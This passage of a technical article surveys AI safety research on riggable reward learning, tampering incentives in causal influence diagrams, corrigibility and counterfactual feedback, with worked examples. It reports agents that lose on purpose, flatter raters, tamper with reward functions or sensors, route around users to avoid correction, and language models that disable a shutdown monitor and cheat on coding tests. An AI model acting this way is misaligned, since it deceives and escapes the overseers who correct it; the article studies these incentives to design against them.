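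If a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", asking the mother yields R_B and asking the father yields R_D. The child can therefore choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother because R_B is worth 10. It can also influence the result when it is uncertain what its parents will say. If BD has probability 0.4 and the other three pairs 0.2 each, the mother says "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.4. Asking the mother is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, against 4.6 for asking the father.

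### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues give an example of why it isn't enough for a learning process to be unriggable. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide its side. On heads it plays white with the reward function R_W, which is 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black with the reward function 1 − R_W. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

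The swap leaves the probability of ending up with R_W at ½, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is always rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent that wins half the games it tries to win expects a reward of 0.5 without the swap and close to 1 with it. So it swaps and then loses on purpose.

*Reward function learning the learning process*, a precursor to the paper, gives a less contrived example. A household robot must find out whether to cook or wash, and it follows the first answer it gets. An adult knows the answer, while an infant, who is one step closer, answers at random. As far as the robot can tell, each is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash", so the process is unriggable, and the best policy is to ask the infant. This saves the robot a step without pushing its goal in either direction, but the robot ends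 up taking instructions from someone who doesn't know the answer.

### How close the two conditions are

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable learning process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a possibly larger set of environments, that gives the agent the same predictions about its observations and, after every complete history, the same expected reward function. The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each history and action has only one possible next observation.

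For the child with four equally likely pairs, no new environments are needed, only stranger reward functions:

- in BB, 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D
- in DD, 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B
- in BD and in DB, 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D

If the mother says "banker", the child averages the BB and BD entries and gets exactly R_B. If the father says "doctor", it averages BD and DD and gets exactly R_D. The averages are correct even though they use entries such as 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which is not the reward for either career.

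*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 follow-up, gives a more intuitive counterpart. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Every question and answer has the same probability as before, but now a single fact, what the ghost wants, determines both parents' answers.

The follow-up uses the ghost to argue that unriggable but influenceable processes are fragile. Suppose the child finds its father's diary and learns that he will certainly say "doctor". Only BD and DD remain, each with probability ½. Asking the mother is now worth 5.5 and asking the father 1, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally and give it nothing to exploit. Strictly, a process is already riggable if the agent might find a diary like the father's, because unriggability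 has to hold from every history the agent can reach. A system that can't steer its goal only because it doesn't know what each rater would say gains that ability as it learns about them.

The theorem is also weaker than it seems. The two processes have the same expected reward functions, so they give every policy the same value, and the same policies are optimal. In the chess example, suppose that the goal is fixed before the game and the coin always lands to match it. If the goal is a white win, the coin lands heads when the agent does nothing and tails when it takes the swapping action; if the goal is a black win, the coin does the opposite. Every history is as probable as before, and the agent can't change the goal. It still swaps, because swapping now puts it on the side that can achieve the goal by losing on purpose. Real coins don't behave like this, and *Learning and manipulating learning*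 warns that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. I would put more weight on that warning than on the equivalence.

### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes can lead to worse behavior than lazy choices of whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, under every reward function the process might select, every possible outcome of the first is worse than every possible outcome of the second.

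The child in the earlier example, who knows that its parents disagree, does this if asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career turns out to be right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score under R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | R_B | R_D |
| Value to the child | 9 | 1 |

Whichever career is right, banking or medicine, asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother. The child still asks the mother, because her answer puts it in the first row of scores, where it gets 9, while the father's answer would put it in the second row, where it would get 1.

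An agent with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy. The proof uses a threshold for each reward function, set between the worst score of the better policy and the best score of the worse one. With the child's numbers, the threshold could be 9.5 for R_B and 0.5 for R_D. The better policy always scores above the threshold and the worse one always below it. If the process is unriggable, both policies have the same expected reward function and therefore the same average threshold, so the better policy must have the higher value. This argument fails for the child because the two policies have different average thresholds. Asking the mother leaves the child below a threshold of 9.5 and asking the father leaves it above a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't show which policy has the higher value.

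Without the penalty, the child sacrifices nothing, since both parents are equally good under either reward function. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has a relabelling under which the agent does sacrifice reward. A relabelling keeps the rule that assigns labels to histories but changes the reward functions the labels stand for, while preserving weighted averages. For the child, let "banker" stand for a reward of 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and let "doctor" stand for −1 and 0. The child gets 1 by asking the mother and 0 by asking the father, so it asks the mother, although asking the father is better by 1 under both labels. Unriggable processes stay unriggable under any relabelling, so the converse also holds.

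Whether a riggable agent sacrifices reward depends on which reward functions are possible, and a designer who uses a learning process because they don't know the right reward function will find this hard to check.

Riggable learning processes cause other problems. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, a robot with a riggable process cooks two pizzas and then walks over to a lever that sets its goal to cooking. The trip makes no more pizza and only ensures that the earlier cooking is rewarded. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action as they go, also fail, because the reward for cooking isn't settled until the robot reaches the lever. With an unriggable process, the agent has no reason to justify its past actions in this way and can use those algorithms normally.

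A riggable rule can look more careful than the alternatives. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, to an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. The AI could ask a guard at random and take the answer as true, or it could first work out which guard is honest and count only that guard's answer. The second rule is riggable. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and about to say "cake", but death is easier to deliver. Since no answer counts until the AI is certain, it can stop investigating, or take control of the guard and force him to say "death". Asking at random may well produce the wrong goal, but it does teach the AI a fact about the world, which is that either an honest guard gave the answer and people want it, or a liar gave it and they don't.

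### Processes that people can change

In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. By definition, a process is unriggable only if the expected reward function is the same for every policy, including policies that flatter the person, hide mistakes from them or lock them out. People change a system's goal in response to what they see it do, so its behaviour affects which changes they make.

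A small addition to an agent's powers can let it steer its learning process. The forum bot in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* earns reward for admitting users who know a password. While it can only check passwords or ask users for them, what it learns depends on what the users know. Once it can also tell users things, it has a reason to give them the password and then ask for it.

This is an awkward result, because the ability to step in is the main reason for keeping a person involved. The owner of the dirt-dumping vacuum robot would want to change its reward. An unriggable process requires the designers to settle such matters beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any process uninfluenceable by learning from what would have happened under a fixed default policy, but that policy must also be specified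 in advance. They hope for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to modify. *Reward function learning the learning process* had already suggested that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities, and that someone should work out how to measure it, which none of the later work discussed here does.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead leaves the goal open to change and removes the agent's reason to interfere with the changes. Hudson calls an agent *corrigible* if its goal gives it no incentive to avoid updates that people send through designated channels.

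Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour reduces the reward by 1 but lets the agent press a button that disables the requests. The expected reward is 10 if the agent takes the direct path and refuses any request, 9 if it takes the detour, and 5 if it takes the direct path and obeys. If the agent is forbidden to refuse, it will take the detour and press the button. Rewarding it enough to make it obey gives it a reason to trigger requests.

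Hudson instead lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, scores every action by the value it would have had if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct path and accepting scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent receives each score as it chooses the action, with no credit for later rewards, so it has no future goal to protect. It takes the direct path and shuts down if asked.

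The agent's actions can affect which updates people send, so a goal of this kind may well count as riggable, but the agent gains nothing by steering them. Hudson proves that the method does not reduce performance before an update arrives, provided that the original goal places no value on the agent's goals in themselves and that the agent's goals affect the world only through its actions.

The evidence from language models is encouraging but limited. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told to pass the tests and that they could disable it, but 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 90% of cases, as expected, because the method keeps the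 original goal and changes only the attitude to correction. Hudson only described this goal in a prompt and leaves training models on it to future work. An agent could also block an update as an unintended side effect of something else.

### What the definitions leave out

A researcher who had worked on similar safety properties raised the most damaging objection to the definitions in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose a learning process selects, with probability 1 whatever happens, a reward function that measures how much the teacher smiles. The agent cannot change what it learns, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher to make them smile.

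The signal maximizer also passes both tests because its reward function never changes, yet it will still embellish its plan. The tests detect an agent that influences people in order to change its own goal, but not one whose fixed goal is to influence people. *Reward function learning the learning process* similarly points out that "do the opposite of what the adult wants" is as uninfluenceable as "do what the adult wants".

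Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Any learning process can be converted into a single reward function that gives each history the score it would have received in the end. For the child with the penalty, that function gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A child who started out with that function would behave identically without rigging anything, so we can't tell from the function whether the original process was riggable. They conclude that their tests apply to learning processes, not behaviour. Calling the child's choice a sacrifice therefore assumes that R_B and R_D were serious candidates for what the child ought to want.

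The same commenter would have started by asking what must be true of the real environment for the teacher to be safe from manipulation, before turning to the agent's beliefs. An agent can have an uninfluenceable learning process just because its prior rules out influence that is actually possible, and it may then behave strangely.

Later researchers have also used "uninfluenceable" in a different sense. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward is uninfluenceable if a person's preferences would develop with the same probabilities whatever policy the AI follows, including doing nothing. This condition applies to the person's preferences rather than the agent's learning process, and neither version implies the other. A parent whose views never change may still say "banker" when flattered, so a learning process that relies on the parent's answers is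 riggable. Conversely, an agent committed to whatever its user wanted on the first day has an uninfluenceable learning process, even if it spends the following year changing the user's mind.

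## Reading tampering incentives from causal diagrams

The tests for riggable learning do not detect when an agent's fixed goal gives it a reason to influence people. Everitt and colleagues study this problem, along with agents that change their own goals, using *causal influence diagrams*. These graphs show an agent's decisions, what those decisions affect and the agent's objective. A designer who knows which things can affect which others can use the graph to rule out some incentives without knowing any probabilities.

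### How to read a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A square *decision node* stands for a choice the agent makes. A diamond-shaped *utility node* stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximize. A round *chance node* stands for anything else that can vary, such as a user's mood or the position of a rock. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their expected sum.

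A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which marks something the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent's policy can respond only to information marked this way. The arrows never form a loop, so a process that unfolds over time needs a separate node for each step, such as S₁, S₂ and S₃ for three successive states.

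*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts and tries to maximize clicks. The choice of posts is the decision node, and clicks are the utility node. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. An indirect path runs from posts to the user's opinions and from opinions to clicks.

The agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a *directed path*, a route that follows the arrows forwards, from a decision node to a utility node. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, so the system may have a reason to change them. The opinions the user started with also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the decision, so the system can't change them even if a different user might click more.

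The formal name for such a reason is an *instrumental control incentive*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, there must be some decision d such that, for every optimal policy π* and given what the agent knows,

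$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

Here U is the agent's utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

Suppose the recommender can show a calm post or an inflammatory one, and the inflammatory one makes the user angry. The calm post gets a click with probability 0.3. The inflammatory post gets a click with probability 0.6 from an angry user but only 0.2 from a calm one. The best policy is to show the inflammatory post. We can test for an incentive by keeping that post but giving the user the mood the calm post would have left them in. The probability of a click falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the system has an incentive to influence the user's mood.

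Now suppose a calm user would also click on the inflammatory post with probability 0.6. The system still shows the post and still makes the user angry, but the anger no longer increases clicks, so it is a side effect and there is no instrumental control incentive.

Both versions have the same diagram. An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, so a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but cannot prove that one is present. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that no rule using the graph alone could do better, because wherever a path exists, some choice of probabilities creates the incentive.

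A designer can remove an incentive by changing the objective so that no path runs through the sensitive variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system still has a reason to choose posts the user likes, but changing the user no longer increases its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach, which works only if the model describes the original user. If the model has learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, its predictions will include the effect the designer wanted to exclude.

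Under a further rule, if every path from a variable to the objective passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues' result about agents that learn the intended reward directly depends on this rule. In the example of the assistant with the uncertain plan, the signal maximizer's description affects the rating, which is its utility node. For the evidence agent, the rating affects only its own choice to carry out the plan or drop it, and that choice affects the intended reward, so the agent has a reason to make the rating informative but no reason to make it high.

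### Two places to tamper

A reward function turns information about the world into a numerical reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish *reward function tampering*, which changes the function, from *input tampering*, which changes the information it receives.

The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could set its score directly. Similarly, in experiments from the 1950s, researchers put an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

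When people train the reward function on their feedback, tampering with the feedback counts as tampering with the function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, one that gives it maximum reward whatever it does.

With input tampering, the reward function works as designed but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Neither kind of tampering covers the dirt-dumping vacuum robot, which doesn't interfere with its reward function or its sensors.

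Writers use the word *wireheading* to mean different things. Everitt and colleagues use it for changes to the reward program or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and classifies it as a kind of reward hacking.

Flattering a rater can tamper with either the reward function or its input, depending on how the developers use the rating. If the reward is the rating itself, the function is fixed and the flattered rater is like a faulty sensor. If the developers use ratings to train a reward model, flattery changes the function.

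This is why Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to what the designers intended. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, such as the agent leaving its code and training feedback alone, and they expect the reward function to match the intended reward under those conditions. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. Similarly, the agent tampers with its input if it changes how its observations depend on the world beyond the range the designers intended. A robot can turn its camera without leaving that range, but taping a photograph over the lens is input tampering. Someone who knew how the environment behaves but not what its parts were for could not tell which actions were tampering.

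### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. Two parameters set the reward the agent gets at every step for each diamond and each rock in that area.

Each of these parameters has its own tile, and the agent switches the parameter between −1 and +1 by standing on that tile. When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designers intend the agent to visit the user's tile and stay off the parameter tiles.

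In the diagram, A₁ is the agent's first action, S₂ is the state that follows, Θ₂ is the reward function in force at that point, and R₂ is the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which the agent moves an object and the reward changes as a result
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, in which the agent changes the reward function and the reward changes as a result

The user benefits from the first path and rarely from the second, but a standard agent maximizes observed reward by whichever path offers more. It may therefore have an incentive to tamper. It has no such incentive if, for example, the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, since the agent can't improve on it. In the gridworld, the optimal agent does tamper, setting both parameters to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

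### Scoring the future with the present reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Schmidhuber proposed that such a program should judge every possible future with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At step k, the agent replaces the standard objective on the left with the one on the right:

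$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can't influence Θ_k, because that reward function was already in place before the agent chose its action. Later reward functions no longer affect the score, so the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ disappears.

However, the agent's later choices will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It might push rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency* (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how each plans for it.

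A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that a change to its reward function will change its later actions. This creates a longer path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the first function still determines the last reward. If the function changes, the agent's later actions will stop serving its present goal, so it has a reason to preserve the function. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the same argument in 2008 for why capable agents would protect their goals.

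A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though all its later actions will follow its current reward function and it will never notice a change to that function. In the diagram of this imagined future, A₂ doesn't depend on Θ₂, so no path leads from Θ₂ to the objective. The agent therefore has no reason to resist or seek a change.

A simplified version of the gridworld, with invented numbers, shows the difference. The agent has ten steps and there is one rock and one diamond. Its present function gives +1 per step for the rock in the goal area and −1 for the diamond. It has three possible routes:

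- The direct route passes the user, who corrects the function, and leaves 6 steps in which to earn reward.
- A detour around the user leaves 4 steps.
- A detour over the diamond parameter tile also avoids the user and leaves 4 steps, and both objects then earn +1. Bringing two objects takes no longer than bringing one.

| Route | What the agent then collects | Standard agent's score | TI-considering agent's score | TI-ignoring agent's score | Intended reward |
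|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, past the user | Diamond | 6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Around the user | Rock | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Over the parameter tile | Both | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The standard agent tampers. The TI-considering agent goes around the user, because a correction would lead it to collect the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −6. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route because it expects to spend 6 steps earning reward for a rock. The user corrects it on the way, and it fetches the diamond instead. The optimal agents in the original gridworld behave the same way.

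The TI-ignoring agent gets the right result partly by luck. It has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user had stood two steps off the direct route, it would have walked past and collected the rock. It would also cross a parameter tile if one lay on its shortest path. Everitt and others identified this risk in a 2016 paper. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it, an agent that ignores future changes to itself may modify itself out of indifference.

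Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. People who train a reward function on feedback expect to keep correcting it, which favours the TI-ignoring version. That version is also simpler to compute, because the agent doesn't need to predict how its reward function will change.

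Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning is naturally TI-ignoring and that some variants of SARSA are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action next. SARSA instead uses the action the agent actually takes next, which a correction may have altered.

### What the missing arrows assume

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, *uninformative* and *state-based*. All three assumptions are needed to show that TI-considering agents have no reason to influence the function except to preserve it. The result for TI-ignoring agents requires only that the function be private and state-based.

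A private reward function has no direct effect on the world, so the diagram has no arrow from Θ to any later state. If others can inspect the function, it can affect later states, and an agent may change its function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. For example, the user might open a second goal area to any agent whose function rewards diamonds. Even the TI-ignoring agent, which likes rocks, then has a reason to step on the diamond tile, because it expects to keep collecting rocks afterwards and to be able to put them in the second area too.

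Privacy is a strong assumption for a real system, because its developers can read its reward function and the reward function is itself a physical object. Hudson similarly objects that the approach in the 2016 work on interruptible agents, the source of the TI-ignoring design, works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals.

An uninformative reward function gives the agent no evidence about how the world will change. Suppose instead that the user knows which of two doors leads to the rocks and tends to glance at it while correcting the agent. A TI-considering agent might then provoke a correction it would otherwise avoid, to see the glance. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as though it won't observe later changes to its reward function.

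A state-based reward function depends on the state of the world and not on the reward parameters. A function that gives a point whenever the diamond parameter is +1 would break the state-based assumption and restore the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. A designer could do this by accident, for example by making the present function reward "getting a high score" in the future. An agent that judges the future by that present function would again be a standard agent.

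Everitt and colleagues accept that many real systems will only partly meet these assumptions, and they recommend judging each case separately.

### Tampering with the reward function's input

Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function does not remove the incentive to give that function false inputs. If the function counts thumbs-up ratings, the agent still has a reason to flatter the raters, whether it protects the function from changes or ignores such changes.

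In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw when it last looked at the goal area. Two tiles let it add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with four fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. In the causal diagram, this tampering follows the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where Θᴼ is the relationship between the world and the observation O.

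If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, covering the camera also blocks the view the agent needs to see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger. An assistant that flatters its user is closer to the second case, since it can often judge the quality of its work without relying on the user's rating.

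Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is a *history-based reward*, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, so it can reflect that the agent visited the fake-diamond tile before looking at the goal. They prove that if some fixed, non-random policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward that avoids the problem. The proof uses a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the gridworld, the agent would get reward only by taking one step up and one to the right, and then stopping.

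This proof is of little practical use, because a designer who already knows the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognize that the agent had done the task by any reasonable means, which is hard when the agent can affect the evidence. History-based rewards also can't prevent function tampering, because the original function can't penalize the agent once another has replaced it. Designers can combine history-based rewards with current-RF optimization to address both kinds of tampering.

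In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a *belief-based reward*, which depends on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead uses a model to predict its future observations, and it summarizes its past in a *belief state*. In the gridworld, an agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still keep track of the real ones, because it saw them earlier and can clear its view again. A belief-based reward therefore gives it nothing for the fakes.

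Likewise, in the plan example, a thumbs-up for an embellished description doesn't change the assistant's belief about the plan, so it wouldn't increase a reward based on that belief.

Belief-based rewards require a function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the reward is the first number in the belief state, which is the probability that a diamond is in the goal area, and the agent's belief is (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order in which the model stores the two probabilities, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1, although nothing in the world has changed. Changes to the predictive model therefore cause time inconsistency too. A TI-considering agent may have a reason to stop people from improving its model, while a TI-ignoring agent does not, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model is private.

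Even with a stable model, the agent may enter belief states that the function misreads. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or its beliefs won't represent it. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that an agent may spread its knowledge over thousands or millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily find or change it. A neural network's belief state may be just as hard to read.

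Everitt and colleagues show that, if their assumptions hold, a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or that function's input, though its reward may still be wrong. Except for history-based rewards, their designs remove tampering incentives by using either the current version of something the agent could change or, as in their counterfactual design, a quantity its actions can't affect.

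### Where the diagrams can mislead

The proof of the path rule covers a single decision, but the gridworld agent makes many. Carey extended the rule by treating every other decision as a chance node. If no path then runs from the remaining decision through a variable to the objective, the agent has no control incentive on that variable at that decision, whatever policies it follows at the others.

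It is harder to tell whether an incentive is present when an agent makes several decisions. Suppose an agent must open a lock whose combination is 9, 9. If it has set the first digit to 9, it has a reason to set the second correctly, but if it has set the first to 8, the second makes no difference. The diagram is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the incentive is present. The rule can still rule incentives out, which is what designers need. A related question, which observations matter to an agent that forgets some of what it has seen, is only partly solved (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*). *MONA* (2025) applies the single-decision rule to each action of an agent that learns only from immediate feedback, including a person's approval of the action in view of its later consequences.

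A more serious difficulty is that the answer can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey's example is a program that uses Q-learning to choose one action. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on the path from action to reward, so the program may have an incentive to influence it. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, its utility is the prediction, so the next state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program is the same in both diagrams, and it may influence the next state just as effectively.

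Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar case in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to score them. The first network behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it has no incentive to do so under the single-decision rule. The diagram omits how the critic learns, which is from the rewards that follow each action. A designer who replaces the reward with somebody's prediction of it should therefore check how the predictor learns before taking a missing path to mean that there is no incentive.

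A causal diagram can also represent the agent's beliefs instead of the real world. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intentional influence using the agent's own causal model and proves that it requires the same kind of path. An agent that wrongly believes it can change its reward function may therefore try to, even if a diagram of the real environment rules out the incentive.

Causal diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge, and a weak incentive can still do damage. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent earned a bonus for relieving three artificial "needs", which rose over time and fell when the agent saw new views, picked up a key or opened a door. Some agents also had an action that reset all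 the needs to zero, which is input tampering.

The bonus had a fixed ceiling. Let D_t be the sum of the squared needs at step t, so that the bonus at each step is the fall in D. Over an episode of T steps, everything in between cancels:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0$$

The three needs start at 0.5 each, so D₀ is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and an agent that never finishes the task can't earn more than that in total, however often it resets its needs. In all 200 layouts checked for each task, an agent with the reset action could earn at least 1.46 by finishing. The best policy uses the reset once or twice and still finishes. On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated that resetting adds only 0.012 or 0.048 to what the agent could earn without it, depending on how fast the needs grow.

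The trained agents did far worse than the best policy. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did. On a second task the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents that could reset their needs kept near-random policies, so they seem more likely to have failed to learn than to have learned to cheat. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with a bonus that agents could trigger themselves, compared with 11 of 20 with no bonus.

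The results cover one standard learning algorithm and two small grid tasks. In those conditions, the diagram correctly identifies a path from the reset action to the reward, but even a calculation of how much the best policy gains from tampering is a misleading guide to what training produces. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, still only 3 of 20 runs succeeded in one setting, although the small-grid calculation had found that the best policy stops resetting at a penalty of just 0.0114. With a penalty of 0.1, every run learned the task.

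## Learning from the feedback that would have been given

An agent can usually affect the feedback it receives, because people respond to what it does. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by using hypothetical feedback, which is what people would have told the agent if it had followed a fixed policy chosen in advance.

### Three envelopes

They introduce the idea with three instructions to a new agent. Each tells it to maximize a reward described in an envelope:

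1. the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago
2. the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour's time
3. the reward that it would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on

The agent can't influence the first instruction, because the message is already written and the agent can only find out what it is. It can completely control the second by putting a reward that is easy to maximize in the envelope. Under the third, the agent can still write its own message, but doing so doesn't help it learn what somebody would otherwise have written. The real envelope is useful only as evidence of that, and tampering with it destroys the evidence.

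### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

The general method starts with a learning process ρ, which may be riggable, and a *default policy* π. For each possible environment μ, it works out which histories the default policy would produce and what ρ would conclude from them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent's real policy does not appear in this formula. Once the default policy is fixed, the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. The method works for any ρ because it applies ρ only to histories that the default policy would have produced.

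In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and it gets a penalty of 1 for asking its mother. If the default is "ask the mother", banking is the right career whichever parent the child asks. Asking the father then scores 10 and asking the mother 9, so the child asks its father. If the default is "ask the father", medicine is the right career, and the child again asks its father, because that scores 1 and asking the mother scores 0.

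Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method, which shifts the reward functions after each action so that their average stays the same as it would have been under the default policy. Suppose one action always selects reward function R, and another selects R or R′ by a coin flip. If the first action is the default, the method replaces the two possible results of the coin flip with 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R. This guarantees only that the process is unriggable, and it can give the agent a reward function that nobody proposed.

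### Asking a parent in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent starts with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which reward function is correct. If it asks neither parent, each reward function has probability ½.

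They compared a standard agent, which uses this learning process directly, with a counterfactual agent, which treats the mother's answer as correct because its default policy is to walk east to her. They trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Value by its own process | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
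|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either way equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

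In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its learning process counts her answer only if she gives it. The standard agent needs five moves to get the answer and the money, while the counterfactual agent gets the money in one.

In the second case, the standard agent takes the money without asking, because asking would reduce the money's value in its calculation from 5, half the full amount, to 0. It scores −0.1 under the correct reward function.

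The third process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence it. The father is closer, so asking him saves two moves. But the parents disagree half the time, and then an agent that asked the father collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to its mother.

The counterfactual agent doesn't always ask, however. In the third case, asking is worth 5.0 and taking the money immediately is worth 4.9. If the mother were one square further away, asking would be worth 4.8, and the agent would take the money without asking.

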